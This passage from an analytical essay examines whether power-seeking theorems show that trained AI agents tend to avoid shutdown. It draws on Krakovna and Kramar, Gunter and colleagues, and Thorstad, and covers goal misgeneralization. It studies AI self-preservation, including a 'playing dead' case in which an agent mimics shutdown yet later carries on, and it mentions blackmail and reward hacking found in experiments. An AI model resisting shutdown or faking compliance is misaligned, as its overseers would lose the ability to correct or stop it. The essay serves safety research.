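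Architecture matters because real networks don't receive states as arbitrary labels. A robot with a camera can learn from a few examples that rooms with green doors bring reward, and apply this to rooms it has never entered. If the same rewards are scattered over the rooms at random, the robot has no pattern to learn and must discover each room's reward separately. Most rearrangements in the orbit may therefore be much harder to learn than the designer's original reward function. Training could respond well to a designer's sensible changes but still respond badly to the rearrangements that the theorem counts.

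Pretraining breaks the symmetry most. A language model has already learned to imitate a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so some behaviours start out common and others almost never occur.

### Fine-tuning from a biased start

A standard way of fine-tuning a language model rewards it for good answers and penalises it for moving too far from its starting policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $u(x)$ the utility of outcome $x$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

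$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[u(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

and the policy that does so has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(x)\, e^{u(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the Boltzmann agent with temperature $\beta$, except for the factor $\pi_0(x)$. Because of that factor, outcomes that were common at the start keep an advantage however one rearranges the utilities.

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.98 for shutting down when asked and 0.01 for each of two outcomes in which it stays on. The three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the optimum's probability of survival. Each of the middle columns covers two of the six permutations, because swapping the utilities of the two survival outcomes doesn't change the probability of survival.

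| Penalty β | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 5 | Shutdown worth 0 | Permutations that favour survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 4 of 6 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 2 of 6 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0 of 6 |

With a weak penalty, the count is the same as for a maximiser. With a strong penalty, the tendency to survive disappears, even though the policy is exactly optimal for its training objective. A survival outcome can become more likely than shutdown only if its utility is higher by at least $\beta \ln 98$, or about $4.6\beta$. At $\beta = 5$ the required difference is about 23, but the utilities differ by at most 10, so no survival outcome can become more likely than shutdown.

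The starting policy can also push the result towards survival. If shutdown starts with probability 0.02 and each survival outcome with 0.49, all six permutations favour survival at $\beta = 5$. A strong penalty preserves the model's earlier behaviour, so it helps only if the starting policy already accepts shutdown.

The initial policy still influences the result when training has no penalty. In an idealised model of training, called the replicator equation, the probability of each outcome grows at a proportional rate equal to its utility minus the current average utility. After training for a time $t$, the probability of $x$ is proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{u(x)t}$, which is the formula above with $\beta = 1/t$. So in this model, training five times as long has the same effect as making the penalty five times weaker. This supports the idea that more training makes a policy easier to redirect,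 at least among outcomes that it sometimes tries.

The replicator equation overstates how easily training can reinforce very rare behaviours, because it lets any outcome with a positive probability grow. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large open-weight language model whose reinforcement learning generated over 100 million rollouts (complete attempts at a task). A behaviour that starts at one in ten billion would probably not occur in any of them, so reward couldn't reinforce it unless training on something else first made it more common. Common behaviours receive more of the reinforcement because they occur more often. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics with a small simulation.

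### Which behaviours spread in training

Reward isn't the only thing that can make a behaviour more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a behaviour can spread merely because it tends to accompany success. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, the change in its average level is

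$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where the covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. If 10% of answers show a trait and an update makes each of them one and a half times as likely, the trait rises to 15%. This is a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait that no answer shows has zero covariance with everything, so it can't spread.

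They tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and only the correct answer earned reward. The share of suggestions that were correct varied from 10% to 90% across runs. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every *incorrect* suggestion on test questions. The equation closely tracked this change, although the reward function did not refer to the suggestions.

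So a short training run can change a model's behaviour a lot, even though there is evidence that reinforcement learning changes its parameters in quite limited ways. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the single largest component of the parameter change recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. According to *The Path Not Taken*, a summary of related work, the updates also appear sparse and barely rotate the structure from pretraining. A small change in the parameters can still reverse a choice, as it did for the model that learned to trust wrong hints.

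Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They argue that such measurements give researchers common ground for testing the arguments about training, which are now mostly qualitative.

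Variety in the training tasks may be one pressure toward strategies that work everywhere. If 1,000 updates are split equally among ten kinds of task, a habit that works for only one kind is reinforced in 100 updates. With a hundred kinds of task, it is reinforced in only ten. A strategy that works for every kind can benefit from all 1,000 updates in both cases. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a mathematical toy model, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at first. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

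If a policy works out what its grader wants and does it, changing the grader's preferences will redirect the policy's behaviour, even in cases that training never covered. The contrastive tests described earlier come close to measuring this. In those tests, Apollo Research found late snapshots of o3 more responsive to the grader than early ones. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. So more reinforcement learning doesn't reliably make a model easier to redirect in this way. The results may differ because of how much training each model had or how varied that training was.

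### What is the parameter of a language model?

The corridor robot's parameter is a list of six numbers, but a language model's behaviour depends on much more than the reward function. The arithmetic experiment used the same reward rule in every run, and whether the model learned to follow the suggestions depended on how accurate they were. One could treat the training data as part of the parameter, but it is unclear what should count as permuting it.

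Data can redirect a model. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data about beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a realistic reinforcement learning run. The model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction, and it improved on dozens of separate tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. If openness to correction includes accepting being switched off, a developer could use such data to push a model towards the small set of outcomes.

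Yet the link between data and behaviour can be hard to trace. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another "teacher" model. The unwanted traits they examined were negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but dropping those prompts from the data did not. The choice of teacher affected negative emotion less. A developer who deleted the examples that seemed responsible would have changed the parameter, here the training data, without changing the behaviour.

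Written instructions are closer to what the theorem needs. Suppose a developer trains a model to follow a ranking of three outcomes, such as room A, then room B, then shutdown. There are six possible rankings. A model that obeys whichever one it is given will stay on under four of them and shut down under the two that put shutdown first. The four-to-two split comes from the set of possible rankings, not from any preference the model has for staying on. The same holds if the ranking is in the prompt, although the decision procedure is then the finished model rather than the training process.

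Most instructions don't rank final outcomes. A request to fix a program, for example, doesn't specify what the model should do if someone tries to switch it off halfway through. Rearranging the words of the request mostly produces nonsense, and rearranging the possible outcomes requires someone to decide first which outcomes to list. One can still test whether a particular change in reward, data or wording redirects a language model's behaviour, but the orbit, the set of rearrangements that the theorem counts over, is defined only after someone has chosen those outcomes.

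## What if training gives the policy a goal of its own?

Developers usually train a system on one reward function, so they learn little about that system by counting what other reward functions would have produced. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead keep the training fixed, suppose that the agent comes out of it with a goal, and ask how many of the goals it could have learned would lead it to avoid shutdown. The learned goal may differ from the training reward, so their argument doesn't require reward to be the agent's target.

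### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar represent the learned goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training is optimal. As with the robot and the green door, we can't tell from the training record which of these goals the agent has.

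Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random place. The agents still ran competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are in the training-compatible set, and the agents behaved as though they had learned to reach the end.

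Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. More varied training helps. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. Each coin in an unusual place removes some goals from the compatible set, because an agent that ignored the coin would no longer be optimal.

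The set is still enormous. It includes a reward function that rewards getting the coin in every level the agent has seen and standing still at the start in every other level. The definition allows this goal, though few people would expect an agent to learn it.

### Swapping shutdown with somewhere to stay

The trained agent is now in a new state, where one action shuts it down permanently and the others keep it running. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the shutdown state and all other states the agent can reach from this one are also new, that no reward is negative, and that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once.

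A state is *recurrent* if some policy is certain to keep returning to it. It could be a room where a robot can rest, or a charging point on a circuit. The proof depends on how often the agent can visit such a state, with later visits counting for less. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ after the choice, the expected discounted visit count is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s_{\text{rec}})\Big],$$

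where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the agent is in the recurrent state and 0 otherwise. For a state that the agent first reaches at step $d$ and then revisits every $k$ steps, this becomes

$$V = \frac{\gamma^{d-1}}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

Shutdown counts as one visit, so the recurrent state needs a count above 1.

| First reached at step $d$ | Steps between visits $k$ | Count at γ = 0.5 | Count at γ = 0.9 | Count exceeds 1 when γ is above |
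|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.26 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.004 | 3.9 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

Proposition 3 in the paper concerns swapping the rewards of shutdown and the recurrent state. Suppose that before the swap, shutdown has a reward of $x > 0$, the recurrent state has a reward of $y$, and shutting down is optimal. If we leave out a factor of $\gamma$ that both totals share, shutting down earns $x$, and heading for the recurrent state earns at least $Vy$ because the rewards along the way can't be negative. So $x \geq Vy$, and since $V > 1$, it follows that $x > y$. After the swap, heading for the recurrent state earns at least $Vx$, while shutting down earns only $y$. Since $Vx > x > y$, shutting down is no longer optimal.

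The swap changes rewards only in states the agent never visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent's training behaviour is still optimal under the new reward function, so that function is also in the compatible set.

Theorem 2 extends this to $n$ recurrent states with counts above 1. There are then $n$ swaps, each producing a different reward function because it moves shutdown's high reward to a different recurrent state. The agent's choice is therefore $n$-fold retargetable away from shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that each orbit within the compatible set has at least $n$ goals that favour staying on for every goal that favours shutting down. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any compatible goal, it avoids shutdown with probability at least $n/(n+1)$, ties aside.

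Suppose the five states in the table are the only reachable recurrent states. At $\gamma = 0.5$, only one of them qualifies, and the bound is 1/2. At $\gamma = 0.9$, four qualify, and the bound rises to 4/5. At $\gamma = 0.99$, all five qualify, and the bound is 5/6.

The true share can be much higher, because the bound doesn't depend on how far a count exceeds 1. For example, if a single recurrent state has a count of 8.1, its reward and the reward for shutdown are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and there is no reward anywhere else, then staying on is better for about 94% of such goals, while the bound is only 1/2.

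### What happens to reward after shutdown

In the 2021 paper, an agent that has shut down keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward forever. The shutdown state therefore has a visit count of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which no other state can exceed, so the swap can fail. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, shutdown has a reward of 1, and a room that the robot first reaches at step 3 has a reward of 0.9. Shutting down earns 10 and the room earns 7.29. After the swap, shutting down earns 9, which is still more than the 8.1 from the room.

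If the agent kept receiving shutdown's reward at every later step, the swap would be guaranteed to work for such a room only when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, and the 2021 paper had already covered that far-sighted case. So Krakovna and Kramar get a result for ordinary discount rates largely because they count shutdown's reward once.

Whether that is reasonable depends on the goal. It is much more reasonable for an agent that wants to keep collecting something, which it can't do when it is off, than for one that wants a house to stay clean. The house can stay clean for years after the agent has stopped.

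The assumption about negative rewards also matters if the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If the agent received that reward at every step forever, adding the same constant to every reward would change no choice, because every policy would gain equally. With a one-time shutdown reward, an agent that stays on receives the constant at every step, while an agent that shuts down receives it only once. In the example with a visit count of 8.1, drawing the two rewards between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1 reverses the result, and staying on is better for only about 6% of goals.

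*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work, in which an agent gets zero reward at shutdown and negative reward everywhere else. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful. Designers often give an agent a small penalty for every step to make it finish faster. If the agent's learned goal includes a similar penalty, it may prefer to stop once nothing left to do is worth that penalty.

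### A place cut off from training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training, which ensures that every reward within reach is free to vary. CoinRun satisfies this assumption, because a coin in the middle of a level never moves to the end. The assumption is stricter than the swap needs. If the recurrent state itself is new, a route back to states from training doesn't affect the swap, because it only gives the agent another alternative to shutting down.

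A route in the opposite direction is a bigger problem. Suppose that during training a robot stayed in a room with a reward of 1 per step and never opened a door that leads to the new situation. Behind the door, shutdown has a reward of 5, and a resting place with a count of 8.1 has a reward of 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in the room earns 9 from the next step on, while going through the door to shut down earns about 4, so the robot's training behaviour is optimal for its original goal. If the two rewards are swapped, going through the door to the resting place earns about 33. A robot with this new goal would have had to open the door during training to act optimally, so the new goal isn't in the compatible set.

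If "optimal" means better than everything the agent could have done, the proof also requires that the agent couldn't reach the new region during training. CoinRun meets this condition as well, because a player in one level can't walk into another. Moving a robot to a different building would also meet it, but having the robot go through a door it had never opened would not, because it could have opened that door during training.

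In a long conversation, a language model is almost always reading text that is new in the sense that nobody has written exactly the same thing before, but that resembles many other texts. Krakovna and Kramar's model doesn't account for resemblance between states, because each state has its own separate reward.

### Optimal again, for a different goal

The 2023 result still assumes optimality in two places. The agent must behave optimally in training for the goal it has learned, and it must then choose the optimal action for that goal in the new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why agents might treat human override as undesirable, is therefore only partly right to describe the result as moving the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility.

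Experiments give reason to doubt that policies are exactly optimal in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese near the top right corner. The agents still used the corner as a guide when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around it, even though heading for the corner was no longer a perfect strategy.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers policies that are only approximately optimal in training. It compares an intended goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy, such as reaching the corner. Pursuing the proxy also achieves the best possible result on the intended goal, except in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, where it may not. If total reward lies between 0 and 1 and training guarantees only a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best,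 a policy that always pursues the proxy can meet that guarantee whenever $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$. For example, if the two goals conflict in 0.5% of training levels and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, an agent could ignore the cheese in every one of those levels and still meet the guarantee. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training is likely to find it.

They also prove that a different training objective removes this possibility. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, and training minimises that shortfall, called regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result falls short by at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of the available levels, however rare those levels were originally.

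The robot that met the fork in only 1% of its training episodes could choose wrongly there and barely raise its average loss. Under the adversarial objective, the mistake would count in full, so the robot could make it only if the loss at the fork were at most $\varepsilon$. But this works only if the designers can generate the situation in training and reward the right choice there. If they never think of including a shutdown request, the adversary can't choose one.

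Assuming that the agent acts optimally in the new situation raises a different problem. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent no information about which new states are good, but that the agent still knows how to reach and revisit them. In CoinRun, skills carried over because the new levels looked like the old ones apart from the coin, but that resemblance also made the agents' choice of goal far from arbitrary. In a place with nothing in common with training, an agent might just walk into a wall.

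The proof doesn't require full optimality here, though. It also covers an agent that often fails, provided that the agent compares plans by a goal. Suppose the agent knows a fixed list of plans and picks whichever is best by its learned goal. The swap argument still works if $V$ stands for the visits that the best plan on the list achieves on average, counting its failures. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a room that the agent can reach at step 3 has a count of 98. A plan that gets there one time in twenty, and achieves nothing otherwise, still has a count of 4.9.

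Whether trained agents do this is less certain. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of the CoinRun agents had learned different proxies. The part that chose actions favoured moving right, while the part that estimated future reward assigned high value to a particular location. It isn't obvious which of these is the agents' goal.

An agent might also follow rules, such as never interfering with an off switch. Tarsney allows that some agents may be averse to seeking power, even when it would maximise their expected utility. He suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is about as likely as an attraction to it. Training that repeatedly rewards compliance would make aversion the more likely of the two.

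### Which compatible goal does the agent learn?

The bound of $n/(n+1)$ relies on a uniform draw from the compatible set. Strictly speaking, no such draw exists if rewards can be arbitrarily large. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) suggests limiting and rounding the rewards to make the set finite, but his main objection is that training does constrain what agents do in new situations.

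Thorstad gives the example of coming across an unattended albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have never been in this situation, but your experience makes it very likely that you would walk away, and adding more options hardly changes that. Under a uniform draw, each further option would make walking away less likely. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems, like people, learn features such as "theft" and "snake" that carry over to new cases. A system could likewise learn that it should honour shutdown requests, especially urgent ones with good reasons behind them.

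In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which one it reached first. Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects.

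The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. This supports the assumption that agents can have something like a goal outside their training.

These results are also evidence against a uniform draw. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, crosses were especially attractive, and the agents still valued features from the first stage after training moved on to a different object. Brown and Young fitted a simple model of how these values develop only to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the preferences of agents with two. If the rewards of unfamiliar states were independent of training, knowing an agent's training history would not help predict its preferences.

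Results vary with the set-up. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young used one kind of network, with a single training run for each sequence, and none of their mazes included a shutdown option. Their results therefore don't show whether a learned goal would lead an agent to accept or resist shutdown.

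A moderate lean would leave some of the bound intact. Suppose that each goal favouring shutdown is up to $w$ times as likely as any of its $n$ swapped partners. The probability of shutdown is then at most

$$\frac{w}{w+n}.$$

With $n = 4$, this is 20% for a uniform draw, 50% for $w = 4$ and 90% for $w = 36$. Training that has taught an agent to accept shutdown in many similar situations could easily produce a large $w$. Thorstad grants that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more would improve safety. But how well training covers these requests depends on the particular system and can't be derived from the theorem.

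### When an agent goes on accepting shutdown

Gunter and colleagues start with an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment and ask whether it would still do so if the environment changed slightly. They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters.

One of Gunter and colleagues' results concerns near-optimal agents with a known reward function. Suppose every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches a safe state in at most $N$ steps on average. Under Theorem 5.7, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal in a sufficiently similar environment then does so in at most $N+1$ steps. They measure similarity with a *bisimulation metric*, under which two states are close if each action brings a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close.

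A near-optimal policy will make the same decision after a small change to the environment if the best option leads by a large enough margin. Suppose shutting down earns 4.5 and the best alternative earns 4.0, so any policy that loses less than 0.5 must shut down. If a small change to the environment moves each value by at most 0.1, the gap is still at least 0.3, so a policy that loses less than 0.25 must still shut down.

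The theorem has an important exception, which Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". They add a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that at each step the agent can try to leave and succeeds with a tiny probability $\delta$. Every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state. The new environment is very close to the old one under the metric, yet the agent never truly shuts down. An optimal agent acts as it did in the old environment, stays in this state for about $1/\delta$ steps on average, and then carries on.

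In this construction, even a willing agent can't reach the real shutdown state. The example is therefore as much about an off switch that doesn't quite work as about a deceptive agent. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring a minimum distance between the safe states and all others.

Reaching a safe state eventually is also a weak form of safety, because an agent could resist for a long time first. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a small chance of shutdown at every step makes any environment pass the test. If that chance is one in a million, shutdown takes at most a million steps on average, whatever the agent does.

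### Language models and small changes

Their other result doesn't require a reward function or an optimal agent. It applies to a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input, such as a language model. A state consists of the model's internal representation of the text so far and facts about the world that the model can't see. An action is the next token, or piece of text, the model produces. Safety is the probability that the model eventually reaches a safe state.

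Theorem 6.5 shows that a small enough change to the environment can't make this probability drop suddenly. The drop, divided by the size of the change, is less than

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states. The number $\lambda$ is close to 1 if the agent tends to linger for a long time before it shuts down. For an agent that waits in one state and has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, $\lambda$ is 0.99.

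With one safe state, the bound is then 10,100. To guarantee that the probability of shutdown falls by no more than one percentage point, the change must be smaller than about one millionth. The measure of change also sums differences over all states, and it grows with the number of states and the steepness of the policy. A language model has so many possible inputs that this permits little change. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small for any practical scheme, and they suggest experiments to test whether models are more stable than the bounds guarantee.

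### Large and small shifts

The two papers are compatible because they start from different knowledge about the agent and consider different changes. Krakovna and Kramar assume we know only how the agent behaved in training, and they consider what happens when it faces an entirely new situation. Gunter and colleagues start with an agent known to accept shutdown and change its surroundings slightly.

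Suppose developers have tested the corridor robot at the fork and know that it shuts down when it should. If they repaint the walls or make the hall a little longer, the stability theorems are relevant. If they move the robot to another building, with a different switch and unfamiliar rooms, the situation is closer to the one Krakovna and Kramar study. Most real changes probably fall between these cases, and neither paper has a theorem that covers them. Varied training helps by leaving fewer situations that are very different from anything the agent has met, as varying the coin's position did in the CoinRun experiments.

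The near-optimal stability result also doesn't protect against goal misgeneralization, as Gunter and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires the reward function that the agent actually optimises. Two goals compatible with training can lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour after a small change, so one would have to check that the margin is large enough for every goal the agent might have learned. The result for smooth policies avoids this problem because it applies to the model's behaviour, whatever its goal.

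That advantage may shrink as models improve. Developers can choose test inputs that resemble those the model will receive in deployment, which keeps its internal representations of the two close together. But Gunter and colleagues expect a more capable model to be better at distinguishing tests from deployment, and its representations of the two to move further apart. Developers can at least measure that distance directly, and so notice when the model's representations of their tests no longer resemble those of deployment.

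## Does "most reward functions" mean "likely"?

A count of reward functions becomes a probability only once somebody says how likely each function is. The theorems that count permutations, from the 2021 paper to Krakovna and Kramar's, give every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may be unrealistic, since it could be that "some orbit elements are more empirically likely to be specified" than others. (An orbit is a reward function together with all its rearrangements.)

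Behaviour that most reward functions favour can still be unlikely if designers choose some reward functions more often than others. For the far-sighted corridor robot, 90 of the orbit's 120 reward functions favour entering the hall and 30 favour shutdown. If designers are nine times as likely to choose any particular one of the 30 as any particular one of the 90, the robot shuts down with probability 270/360, or three quarters, even though the theorem is still true.

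### How many states is shutdown?

Equal weights would be easier to defend if there were only one way to divide the world into states. The robot's three-to-one split arises because the model has one resting state for shutdown and three for survival, which are rooms A, B and C. More generally, suppose a far-sighted agent can choose among $k$ resting states that count as shutdown and $m$ that count as survival, all with different rewards. The share of the orbit that favours survival is then

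$$\frac{m}{m+k}.$$

Thorstad uses this dependence to build an objection he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that are each one step away from all the others. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. With nine Dreamland states and the same three rooms, only a quarter of the orbit favours survival.

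| Description of the building | Shutdown or Dreamland states | Survival states | Share that favours survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shutdown state, three rooms | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Nine Dreamland states, three rooms | 9 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Nine Dreamland states, ten places to stand in each room | 9 | 30 | 10/13 |
| One shutdown state, all rooms treated as one state | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The 2021 results support entering Dreamland more strongly than avoiding shutdown. If the robot can also stay put in each Dreamland state, its paths there include a step-for-step copy of every path through the hall to a room. Proposition 6.9 then applies, so Dreamland tends to be optimal at every discount rate. The shutdown result covers only agents that maximise long-run average reward.

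Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then people could easily fix the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the nine states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible, but it means we can no longer infer much about what agents will do from the number of states, including from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

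The easy fix would work only for agents whose reward depends on which sheep they count. An agent that wants to deliver coffee gains nothing from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. Under the second answer, part of the theorem's result still holds. If the nine states must always share one reward, there are only four rewards to rearrange among the resting places, and three quarters of the rearrangements favour survival again. But deciding which states to group before counting already requires a judgement about what the agent's goals are likely to be about.

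The description also affects whether the tendency is to avoid shutting down at all or only to avoid shutting down immediately. In a forum exchange about the 2021 paper, a commenter considered a robot in a room with a vase. Every state with the vase intact has a counterpart with the vase broken, so swapping the two turns each goal that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase. Turner replied that he had meant only that most agents would not break it *immediately*.

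Something similar holds for an off switch. Suppose a robot can leave the furniture in any of three arrangements and then either stay on or switch itself off for good. Three of the six final states are then "off", so a far-sighted robot eventually switches itself off under half of the reward functions in the orbit. But shutting down immediately is best only if the highest reward is for being off with the furniture as it is now, which is true for a sixth of them. The one-sixth figure matters more to someone who wants to turn the robot off now.

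### A log of every action

Turner had said on AXRP that the tendency disappears in deterministic environments if goals can depend on the agent's whole history. In another part of the forum exchange, a commenter turned this into an objection. A log of the agent's past actions can be added to each state of any environment without affecting anything else. Different histories then always lead to different states, so the map of the environment becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere. With independent random rewards, every state has the same POWER.

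For example, suppose a robot presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps, and pressing the left button at the first step shuts it down. After a shutdown, the buttons do nothing, but the log still records which ones the robot pressed. Ten presses can therefore produce 1,024 different logs, and half of them begin with "left". If the reward depends on the final log, as many goals favour shutting down as favour staying on. If the log stopped at shutdown, there would be one log for shutting down and 512 for staying on.

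Turner agreed that most goals over these enlarged states don't favour any particular kind of action, but he thought the goals people might give an agent are much more structured than random preferences over histories. He also found the log unnatural, because it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been blown up, which a security camera could not do. The commenter replied that any deterministic, time-reversible world implicitly contains such a log, because one could work out the past from a complete description of the present. The exception is when different actions have exactly the same effect.

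One natural response is to give simpler goals more weight, since few simple goals depend on the exact order of ten button presses. Turner and the commenter both considered this, but Turner didn't think it would obviously have the effect the commenter wanted. It would also replace the theorem's equal count with a weighted one, so someone would have to show that the tendency still holds under the new weights.

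### Permuted values and actual agents

Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He calls this the "motivational inertness" of permuted values. In his example, an agent in the eight-state building values shutdown at 3, each left-hand room at 2, each right-hand room at 1 and everything else at 0. If it is far-sighted, it shuts itself down. These eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that maximises its long-run average value, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them, ties for best in 149 and is worse than some alternative in 1,210. None of these counts affects what the agent in the example does.

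An agent's uncertainty about its reward function doesn't give it a reason to consider permutations of that function. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad points out that such an agent would already take the possibilities into account when it maximises expected reward.

The count might instead be taken to show that an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have come out of training with one of the other arrangements of rewards. Thorstad replies that the 2021 model can't show this because it doesn't include training. He gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. That person could not easily have had these values reversed, and listing more bad options hardly makes any of them more likely.

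This is a sound criticism of using the 2021 theorem to make predictions, but some swaps do come about easily. The CoinRun agents, for example, behaved as though they valued the end of the level and not the coin, because the coin was always there during training. Swapping helping for robbing is harder, because most people's upbringing distinguishes the two very thoroughly. Whether a system could easily have learned to resist shutdown therefore depends on how often its training distinguished accepting shutdown from whatever else brought reward. Later theorems do include training, but they still weight the permutations equally.

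### What designers would have to get right

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. They grant that we have some prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to specify the reward functions in an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

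The argument from ignorance is a useful reply to someone who assumes that an agent will accept shutdown unless its designers give it a survival instinct. It can't establish much more, because the people who build a system know a good deal about its training, and someone who knew nothing would also have no basis for choosing one description of the states over another.

The argument from difficulty is better. A reward function that makes a robot shut down is easy to write, because shutdown only needs the highest reward, but that robot would switch itself off at once and do no work. Designers want it to work until somebody asks it to stop. Suppose shutdown on request and shutdown without a request are separate states, and the robot's only other resting places are three rooms. For a far-sighted robot to behave as intended, requested shutdown must have the highest reward and one of the rooms the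 second highest. If five different rewards are assigned to these five states at random, this happens 15% of the time. With ten rooms, the figure is less than 8%.

A designer wouldn't assign the rewards at random, but even the intended ordering has a flaw, because a robot that values requested shutdown above everything else has a reason to provoke the request. This problem comes from the structure of the task and would remain however the orbit is weighted. It supports the worry better than the count of reward functions does, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

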